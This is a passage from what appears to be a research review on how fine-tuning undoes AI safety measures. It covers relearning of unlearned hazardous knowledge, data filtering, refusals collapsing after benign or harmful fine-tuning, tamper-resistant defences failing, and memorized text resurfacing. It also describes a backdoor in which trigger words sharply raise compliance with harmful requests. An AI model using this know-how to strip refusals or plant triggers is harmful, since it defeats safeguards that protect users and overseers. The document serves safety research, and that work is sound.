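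They also had a 3B Llama model unlearn facts about celebrities, then retrained it on a tenth of them. Its accuracy on the remaining facts rose from 0% to 68% after unlearning with gradient ascent, to 53% after RMU and to 18% after NPO. The lower figures are hard to interpret. The researchers stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to 33%, the level of random guessing, so the starting score of 0% probably counts only questions that the model then got wrong. A model that simply guessed again could get about a third of those right. The 68% is therefore good evidence that the model recovered the facts, but guessing alone could explain the 18%.

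### Relearning from harmless text

Someone who fine-tunes an unlearned model for ordinary purposes probably won't have the forget set, or even know it existed. McKinney and colleagues tested what might happen to such a model. They took models unlearned with their own method, with RMU and with ELM, and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set, for 200 steps of eight examples each.

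None of the methods withstood this fine-tuning. Nearly all of the lost biology performance came back, and for RMU and ELM, training on the Wikipedia text alone was enough. The Gauss-Newton method resisted training on Wikipedia best but failed when the model was trained on related papers. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. In a 3B Qwen model unlearned with gradient ascent, accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 0% to 64%. With NPO it reached only 18%, which guessing could again explain.

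If developers knew which harmless text is most likely to undo unlearning, they could watch for it. Hu and colleagues built a benchmark, BLUR, that includes text at three levels of relevance to the unlearned material. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, for example, the most relevant text described Harry Potter without answering any test question, the next was about wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless filler that designers use. The researchers then measured how much of the original model's answers reappeared, on a scale from 0 to 1.

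| Unlearned topic (by gradient ascent) | Before relearning | After closely related text | After loosely related text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that more relevant text brings back more knowledge. Their results for famous people fit this less well than the others, since the loosely related text, about car brands, worked almost as well as text about films and celebrities. The score is also rough because it counts words shared with the original answer, so it can rise when a damaged model merely starts writing normal sentences again.

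Yoon, Hong and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026). BLUR's texts differ in length, so training on each for one full pass gives the longer ones more steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as the other texts.

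The researchers suspected that sentence structure mattered more than topic for relearning, and tested this on TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors. They made a model unlearn 10 of the authors and checked whether it could still give their full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same 10 authors, such as where they were born. The other contained requests for full names in the same wording, but for authors the model had been allowed to keep. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set did not bring the forgotten names back, however long they tried, but training on the second restored them within a few updates.

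Yoon and colleagues trace this to the repetitive wording of the forget set. Almost every answer begins with some version of "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppresses those words more than the names that follow. Fine-tuning on similar sentences makes the wording likely again, and the model then produces the names too.

This experiment does not fully separate structure from content, because the second set also asked for the same kind of fact. The researchers got better evidence by paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning, so that its questions no longer followed one pattern. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied version, training on the second set no longer restored any names. The model also kept more of what it knew about the other authors.

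The evidence that structure matters is weaker for less uniform material. Yoon and colleagues measure similarity by counting the character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, and BLUR's three Harry Potter texts score nearly the same, at 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18. Those scores are consistent with the texts' similar effects but do little to show that structure caused them. Topic may also matter, since biology papers did much more damage than Wikipedia to McKinney and colleagues' own method.

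If structure does matter, companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data have a problem. They could screen the data for forbidden topics, but they could hardly refuse every dataset whose questions happen to be structured like those in the forget set.

Such a company does have another option, since it keeps control of the weights. McKinney and colleagues recorded the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, then added it to the fine-tuned model:

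**new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)**

This repair takes a single addition and no further training. It lowered the biology score again even when the fine-tuning had used the forget set, and it worked better with the paper's own method than with RMU or ELM. The repair was only partial, though, and it can't protect an open-weight model, because users can leave it out.

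### Knowledge the model never had

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a model that never learned it should behave differently under the same treatment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats.

Their filter has two stages. The first passes any training document that contains fewer than two terms from a list, which a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the topic. In the second, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents identifies which of the remaining documents to exclude. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for pretraining they discarded everything the word list caught, 8.4% of all documents. For one version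 of the model, they used the classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the word list had caught.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the training data lowered models' scores on biothreat questions without any visible loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. At the end, the models were still substantially resistant to relearning the material. The safeguards added after training that they tested for comparison failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

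This is a harsher test than Deeb and Roger's because the new text contains the missing knowledge, so the model can learn it in the normal way. Training stopped at 10,000 steps, after two passes through the documents, and the experiment did not establish how much more the models would need to learn the material fully.

Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, which, much like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful topics. For a company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes, this may matter more than the 10,000-step result.

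However, filtering does not stop a model from using a fact it is given. Filtered models did well on the biothreat questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

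Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is also not very much in absolute terms, since it took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than compute, because producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

Filtering also seems to work better for some properties than others. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, which a filter can catch, while a tendency to be rude or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on such knowledge.

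The work of O'Brien and colleagues also raises doubt about many other results in this field, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested without showing the options. In studies that use the original questions, a model may regain part of its score by getting better at guessing. Better guessing probably can't explain scores that return almost to their original level, but it makes partial recoveries harder to judge.

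### Attempts at lasting removal

Filtering the training data can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. One alternative is the distillation method of Lee and colleagues, described earlier, in which a fresh network learns to imitate the unlearned model. In tests on small models that had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, the copies relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than the models they imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

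The result depends on how well the unlearning worked. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for a method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain about the forget set. The copy of the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO, that only partly destroys the old one. It mixes the unlearned weights with random noise N:

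**damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβN**

In UNDO, α sets how much of the old network to destroy and β scales the noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned model until it has recovered its useful skills. A higher α makes the removal more durable but requires more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, which could matter more than the saved computation because labelling all the data is often impractical.

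Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. On Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge in every configuration, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU. Some other methods offered a similar balance between keeping skills and removing knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. That is plausible, but the full repair has to be tested on a large model before anyone can assume that the method would work as well there.

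In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the directions in which a model's activations vary across the forget set. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest. Standard unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes in the minor directions were more likely to last.

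In a simplified model of training, relearning reverses a share of roughly 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of a change in a given direction, where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 90% of a change in a dominant direction, the same training would have reversed only about 2% of a change in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

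Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, therefore removes the dominant directions from the calculation before unlearning begins, so that unlearning acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure, retraining the model on four-fifths of the facts and testing it on the rest. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining, with the persistence of the removal in brackets, where 1 means the removal held completely.

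| Facts | Original score | RMU | Strong earlier combination | Same combination with minor components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security (WMDP) | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% (0.10) | 20.2% → 37.2% (0.55) | 25.9% → 31.6% (0.82) |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% (0.38) | 22.1% → 29.7% (0.82) | 22.8% → 26.4% (0.91) |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% (0.12) | 32.7% → 39.4% (0.81) | 25.9% → 30.9% (0.88) |

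The "strong earlier combination" pairs a method that disrupts the model's internal processing with a technique that removes dominant directions from each training update. This combination produced most of the improvement over RMU before Xiao and colleagues added their own method. Adding their method to plain RMU barely helped with computer security, where accuracy after retraining was 53.9% instead of 54.6%. The persistence figures are approximate because they use the original model's score before any retraining as the control.

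Even so, scores of 26% to 32% after retraining are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and general knowledge barely declined. These results are much better than those of the methods Deeb and Roger tested in 2024 with nearly the same procedure. Similar gains appeared in a Gemma and a Qwen model of similar size.

It is less certain whether the knowledge is erased. According to the formula, a change in a minor direction also reverses, but after more steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that updates in these directions largely cancel out across training examples, so even unlimited relearning could not reliably rebuild them, but this too rests on a simplified model. They retrained on four-fifths of a question set, a tiny fraction of the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. Putting an unlearned model and a filtered one through the same long retraining would show how much of the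 difference between them remains.

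## Does safety training survive fine-tuning?

Safety training mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can undo those refusals quickly. In some experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made a model answer most harmful requests, while in others 1,000 harmless examples changed almost nothing. The fine-tuning method and the choice of data explain part of the difference. People who try to remove the refusals from an open-weight model nearly always succeed, even when its developer has trained it to resist their removal.

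### What safety training changes and how researchers test it

Pretraining does not specifically teach a model to treat a request for a phishing email differently from a request for a wedding speech. Developers teach this distinction by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for answers that people or another model judge to be safer.

Safety training often produces a rather narrow habit. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave chat models 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to the harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". The most common opening among responses to the harmless ones appeared only about 1% of the time.

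Researchers test refusals by sending a model a fixed set of harmful requests and judging its answers. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the harmful-compliance rate was the share that scored 5.

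Other researchers count answers that contain no refusal phrase, or use StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that rises with how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions. A damaged model may stop refusing without writing anything useful, so these measures can give different results, and small differences between studies mean little.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues gave the first widely cited demonstration that even benign fine-tuning weakens refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests the models complied with rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly weakened refusals slightly less. Refusals consistently weakened more for requests about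 malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other harmful requests.

Most of the safety training was still working. Assuming a model without it would answer every harmful request, persistence was about 0.72 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.84 for Llama. These figures are somewhat lower if such a model would refuse a few requests. By comparison, fine-tuning on a small set of openly harmful examples raised compliance with harmful requests to 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama. The Llama results came from the officially recommended settings, and a higher learning rate with smaller batches generally weakened safety further.

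Later experiments have found much larger losses. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already trained to refuse. They also gave some copies extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which reduced harmful compliance to 0%. They then fine-tuned every version on Alpaca, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights.

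| Model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
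| Qwen, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

Full fine-tuning for five passes through 100 ordinary examples made every version answer most harmful requests, including those that had scored perfectly beforehand. The versions with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than the models as released.

Training on the same 100 examples also lowered the released Llama's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%, a drop that a careful developer would probably notice. Qwen lost only about five points on MMLU while its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose to 64%, so a general loss of ability does not fully explain the loss of refusals.

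### Is the training data to blame?

Earlier research attributed the damage to safety training to a minority of unusual examples. Each training example pushes the weights in a direction given by its gradient, and some harmless examples push in much the same direction as harmful ones. If only those examples caused the damage, a fine-tuner could prevent it by leaving them out.

Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca's examples by how much they conflicted with safety and fine-tuned Llama on the 100 that conflicted least. Harmful compliance still rose to between 53% and 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for 100 random examples. With another ranking method it reached 62% to 71%, and in one version the least-conflicting examples did more damage than random ones. Choosing examples carefully can reduce the loss of safety, but it did not come close to preventing it. Even the least-conflicting examples may conflict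 a little with safety, so the experiment does not fully rule out that conflict as a cause.

Other evidence suggests that what a model learns from the fine-tuning data matters a great deal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned three models on a cleaned version of Alpaca and found their refusals almost intact. They then created harmless requests that the original model tended to refuse, and paired them with helpful answers. Training on these pairs made the models considerably more willing to answer harmful requests, although an automatic moderation tool flagged none of the examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from training a model not to refuse, whatever the subject. A developer who only wants to make an overcautious model more helpful could therefore weaken its refusal of harmful requests, and screening the data for harmful content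 would not reveal the problem.

The two papers seem to contradict each other on ordinary Alpaca data, but the fine-tuning method may explain much of the gap. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.01 for harmfulness on a five-point scale before fine-tuning with LoRA and 1.00 afterwards. LoRA also did not weaken the released Llama's safety in Guo and colleagues' experiment with 100 examples.

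LoRA does not always preserve safety training, however. Harmful compliance was far higher after LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples than on 100. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) also used LoRA, on a Llama 2 model they had trained to refuse harmful requests. Harmful compliance reached 66% after fine-tuning on maths problems and 46% after programming tasks, but only 6% after training to classify film reviews.

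Reinforcement learning may do less damage to safety training in some cases. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) examines training in which an automatic check rewards correct answers and a penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the original's. It offers a proof that safety does not decline if the reward is statistically independent of safety. This condition seems plausible for school mathematics but less so for computer security, where a correct answer may also be dangerous. The paper also cites earlier findings that other forms of reinforcement learning erode refusals.

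The problem also affects image generators. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned generators on harmless pictures after various methods had suppressed their ability to produce nudity, violence and other unsafe content. Many began producing unsafe images again, while their general image quality remained high. For most of the more robust safety methods, LoRA again did less damage than full fine-tuning.

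### Why refusals are so fragile

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will usually continue as a refusal. If fine-tuning makes the apology less likely, it also makes the refusal less likely.

Guo and colleagues reduced harmful compliance in fine-tuned Llama models, without any further training, by forcing answers to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. A model can therefore sometimes apologise and then help anyway.

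Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest why the opening is so easy to replace. They trained Llama-3-8B to respond to harmful requests with one fixed refusal, one fixed, unrelated sentence, or a refusal written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also used them on new harmful requests. A stock refusal therefore seems to be learned much like any other memorised string, with little connection to what the request means.

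Safety training survived further fine-tuning somewhat better when its refusals explained what was wrong with each request. After further training on harmless data, a Mistral model trained with fixed refusals gave harmful answers to 87% of requests, compared with 70% for one trained with tailored refusals. The second model had started at 11%, so it also lost most of its safety training. Across three model-dataset pairs, tailored refusals beat the best alternative by one to eight percentage points.

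A second account locates refusals in a small part of the model. Guo and colleagues cite research that traces them to a few neurons, layers or directions in the model's activations. They looked for similar concentration in the weights, using the Fisher matrix:

**F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ**

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct response to prompt i, and N is the number of prompts. The matrix's largest eigenvalues correspond to the directions in which a small change to the weights affects those responses most. For refusals, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the total across the top 64, compared with 27% for science questions. If a few directions matter this much, an update that moves the weights along one of them could do a lot of damage to the model's refusals.

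By another measure, though, refusals were only somewhat more concentrated, depending on about eight significant directions compared with about 11 for science questions. The science answers survived fine-tuning much better, so concentration alone probably cannot explain the difference in durability.

Guo and colleagues argue that a model learns to recognise harmful content in pretraining, and that safety training connects that recognition to refusal. They think fine-tuning breaks this connection but leaves the recognition intact. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in part of the last layer had increased 11.2 times for refusals but only 1.2 times for science questions.

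They also estimated which words each layer made the model more likely to produce. In the fine-tuned model, support for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but support for compliant words grew earlier and ended up higher. This is good evidence that some tendency to refuse remains in the model, at least for the first token of the answer.

They also restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing by copying the safe model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model. This result is less informative than it looks. The last layer comes immediately before the model chooses a word, so copying its activations would carry over almost any difference between two models, wherever it arose.

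If the routing account is right, lost refusals should be easy to restore, and they were. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This suggests that fine-tuning suppressed the refusals rather than erasing them, but that is uncertain without a baseline from a model that never had safety training. Stock refusals are quick to learn, so the fast recovery could partly be new learning.

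These explanations are compatible, because a routing step could depend on a few sensitive directions and act mainly by determining the first words of the answer. The elasticity hypothesis, that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretraining, concerns many properties besides refusals, and a later section discusses it.

### Can developers make refusals resist tampering?

Someone who tampers with a model tries to remove its refusals. A company that keeps its weights private can inspect customers' fine-tuning data and test the resulting model, but the developer of an open-weight model has to build in any protection before release. Researchers have therefore developed tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make refusals hard to remove.

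Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 such defences and sorted them into two strategies. Anchoring tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at all. Self-destruction lets it learn, but arranges for its general abilities to collapse in the process, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. Several defences of both kinds rehearse an attack during training and minimise a loss of this form:

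**L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)**

L_align keeps the released weights θ safe and useful. θ′ is the weights after a short simulated attack, R penalises unwanted behaviour in the model with those weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Anchoring might penalise a model that no longer refuses after the attack, while self-destruction penalises one that still works well.

Some defences simulate an attack during training, but the simulation has to be short because the developer must repeat it many times. Other defences protect the model against changes up to a certain size, scramble its current internal representation of harmful content, or tie harmful learning to a loss of ability. All of them prepare for a limited attack, and nothing enforces the protection once somebody else has the weights. An attacker who keeps training can eventually push the model beyond the changes the developer prepared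 for.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four open-weight models and continued the same harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 with the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over about the same part of training as in the undefended model.

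One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness score of one model, Zephyr-7B, below 0.07 throughout the attack, but it had already lowered the model's average score on four general tests from 66% to 43% before the attack began. When Qwen3 was given the same defence, harmful training nearly halved its general ability, which may count as a success if the aim is to leave the attacker with nothing useful. Each result comes from a single run, and the attack made only three passes, so even the protection VAA gave Zephyr might not survive longer training.

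In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared more models under uniform conditions. They subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights to nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning and interference with internal activations. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale under at least one kind of tampering. Smaller trials with models of 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

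Some of the 21 models had only been pretrained and had little safety training to lose, so the count slightly overstates how many safeguards failed. But five were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, and these did little better than the original. The most successful defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. It also reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from about 45% to 18%, partly because the model failed to give answers in the requested format.

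Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others, which found that developers of defences against harmful fine-tuning often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When independent researchers tested the defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

The gap probably arises because developers tend to test a defence against a fixed attack similar to the one they designed it for, whereas independent testers try many. Zloczower and colleagues cite an earlier re-examination of TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in which changing the random seed, the training software or the prompt format was enough to overturn the original conclusions. The filtered models in the previous section lasted longer, but they were protected by missing knowledge rather than a trained refusal.

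Tamper-resistant training may still be useful against weaker threats. Hossain and colleagues tried a much milder attack, with few training steps and a small share of harmful data, and tuned two defences against it. On Qwen3 8B, a defence called Booster cut the resulting harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. The improvements were smaller on two Llama models, and no defence withstood the full-strength attack. Such training might help a company worried about a few bad examples slipping into its customers' data, but it would not stop somebody determined to remove the refusals.

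### What a well-meaning fine-tuner can do

A fine-tuner who wants to keep a model's refusals has much better options, because they control the training. The simplest is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues added between 250 and 1,000 such examples when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. The rate of harmful compliance was about 20–22%, compared with 31.8% without the added examples, but this was still well above the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 examples worked no better than adding 250.

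Alssum and colleagues had far more success with methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The table shows harmful compliance and task scores for their Llama 2 model after harmless fine-tuning.

| Method | How it protects refusals | Maths: harmful compliance | Maths: task score | Code: harmful compliance | Code: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
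| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | Repeats stored safety examples and copies the safe model's outputs on them | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | Corrects updates that would worsen performance on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | Keeps internal activations on the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
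| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

DER adds a second term to the ordinary training loss:

**loss = task loss + λ‖f(x) − z‖²**

For a stored harmful request x, z is the list of scores the safe model gave to every possible next token, and f(x) is the corresponding list from the model in training. The model therefore has to match all of the safe model's scores as well as the wording of its refusals, which may be why DER did so much better than simply adding refusals. But the two experiments used different models and safety data, so they do not settle whether this explains the difference.

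The stored examples amounted to 5% of the task data, or 250 for the maths problems. In a harder test, where 10% of the user's data was harmful, DER kept compliance at 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50. LwF also kept compliance low in that test, but compliance rose to 56% when 20% of the data was harmful.

The protection has drawbacks. DER lowered the maths score by almost three points. In the test with some harmful data, it also made the model refuse 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With LwF, the model refused 3.0% of them. For a medical or legal assistant, whose users often ask about alarming subjects, that difference could matter more than a few points on a task.

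These replay methods also need suitable safety data, and developers rarely publish what they used, even when they release the weights. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) instead have the model generate its own safety examples, which they mix into the fine-tuning data. They report that the model loses much less of its safety training, with task performance comparable to ordinary fine-tuning. Only the original developer can add examples of good behaviour to pretraining, an approach discussed in a later section.

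Another option is to repair the model after fine-tuning, since Guo and colleagues needed few examples to restore refusals. Their repair had little effect on most general abilities, but in one version of Llama it lowered accuracy on a reading test by almost 11 points.

Models still need testing when these methods are used, and a single good result may not stay valid for long. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3 8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. The model's weights kept moving in a direction associated with harmful behaviour. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, fast part of this movement, but then dropped below 1 even as the movement slowed. A model that passes a safety test after one update may therefore fail after the next, so fine-tuners should repeat the test every time the weights change.

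If a model refuses all 330 harmful requests in Qi and colleagues' test set, its true rate of harmful compliance on similar requests is probably below 1%. But an average can hide a serious failure in one category, such as fraud, because the damage from fine-tuning varies by subject. The test can also miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues built a model that answered 4.2% of the plain requests but 63.3% when a few trigger words followed them.

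## Does memorized training data survive?

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word. This is useful when a medical model recalls a clinical guideline, but the text may also be a copyrighted novel, a company's code or a patient's history. Anyone who builds on such a model may inherit that text without knowing it.

Fine-tuning can make memorized text harder or easier to extract. In one experiment, a fine-tuned code model could no longer reproduce about two thirds of the passages it had memorized. In others, fine-tuning restored models' ability to reproduce text from books, which earlier training had suppressed.

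### Memorized and extractable text

A model has memorized a passage if its weights encode that particular passage, so that the model gives it a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) calls 50 tokens (roughly 37 words) the field's minimum for ruling out coincidence.

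A model that completes a passage exactly when given its context has almost certainly memorized it. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized the passage, because a different prompt might still work. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) gave a fine-tuned model 100 tokens of context for each of 1,000 passages, and it completed 15.5% of them exactly. With 250 tokens it completed 23.5%, so the shorter prompts alone would have missed about 80 passages that the model could reproduce.

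During post-training, chat models learn to answer a user rather than continue a text, and some developers also train them not to recite memorized text. Extraction tests may therefore all fail to recover text that the model's weights still hold.

### How much fine-tuning removes

Salerno and colleagues tested StarCoder2, a family of open code models whose training data is public. They took 1,000 passages that each appeared more than three times in the Java files in that data. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 other Java files. The table shows how many passages the models completed exactly from 100 tokens of context.

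| Model | Before fine-tuning | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 38.9% | 8.7% | 10.5% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 39.5% | 1.5% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 45.5% | 14.5% | 15.5% |

The largest model went from 455 extractable passages to 155, so it lost about two thirds of what it could reproduce. Salerno and colleagues describe the drop as a loss of about 30% of the previously extractable samples, but it is a drop of 30 percentage points.

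Almost all of the loss came in the first pass. The 7B model then partly recovered, from 15 reproducible passages after one pass to 116 after three, although the researchers had excluded the test passages from the new files. This suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed at least some of the roughly 100 recovered passages rather than erased them. Some of the recovery could also have come from the model getting better at Java, which would let it guess more routine code.

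Guessing also makes the other figures harder to interpret. Before any fine-tuning, the 3B model could already complete 120 of 917 passages from the new files, which it had supposedly never seen. Of those 120, 107 were licence notices, which programmers copy from one project to the next. A model with no memory of the tested files would therefore score above zero, and nobody can calculate persistence exactly without knowing that score.

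Memorized text lasted much better in Meditron-7B, a medical model that its developers made by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 on guidelines and research papers. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine: Prevalence, Characteristics, and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on medical exam questions. The model reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens for 8.85% of the guideline texts tested before fine-tuning and 7.90% afterwards. The rate for Llama 2, the control, was 0.55%, so persistence was about 0.89.

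Li and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned model reproduced the same passages as the original. They report that up to 87% of the memorized content remained, as a share of everything that either model reproduced. Of what the original reproduced, between 71% and 93% remained, depending on how much context they supplied. The fine-tuned model also reproduced some guideline passages that the original had not. The exam questions used for fine-tuning are unlikely to have contained those passages, so they were probably in the weights before fine-tuning.

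The two experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues used LoRA, and exam questions are not much like clinical guidelines. Salerno and colleagues appear to have trained all the weights, on the same kind of text they were testing.

Keeping some of the old data in the training mix also helps memorized text survive, much as it preserves backdoors. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares a model called Comma with DFM Decoder, which its developers made by training Comma further on a mixture that was one third old data. The share of outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from the old data fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. With an English cue word added to the prompts, the share fell proportionally much more, from 10.9% to 6.5%, so the measured loss depends partly on the prompt.

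### Books that came back

In *Memorization* (2025), Ma, Domingo and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 70B on nine public-domain books: the pretrained model and a version that Meta had further trained to follow instructions. They gave each version 500 tokens of a book and compared the next 30 tokens it generated with the book's next 30. Their main measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that two passages share divided by the number that appear in either.

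The pretrained version had a median similarity above 0.4 for five of the nine books, with a perfect score for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The instruction-tuned version scored close to noise on all nine. After it was fine-tuned for one pass on 500 or 1,000 passages from 43 other books, its scores rose again for the same five books, reaching about 0.9 for *Alice*.

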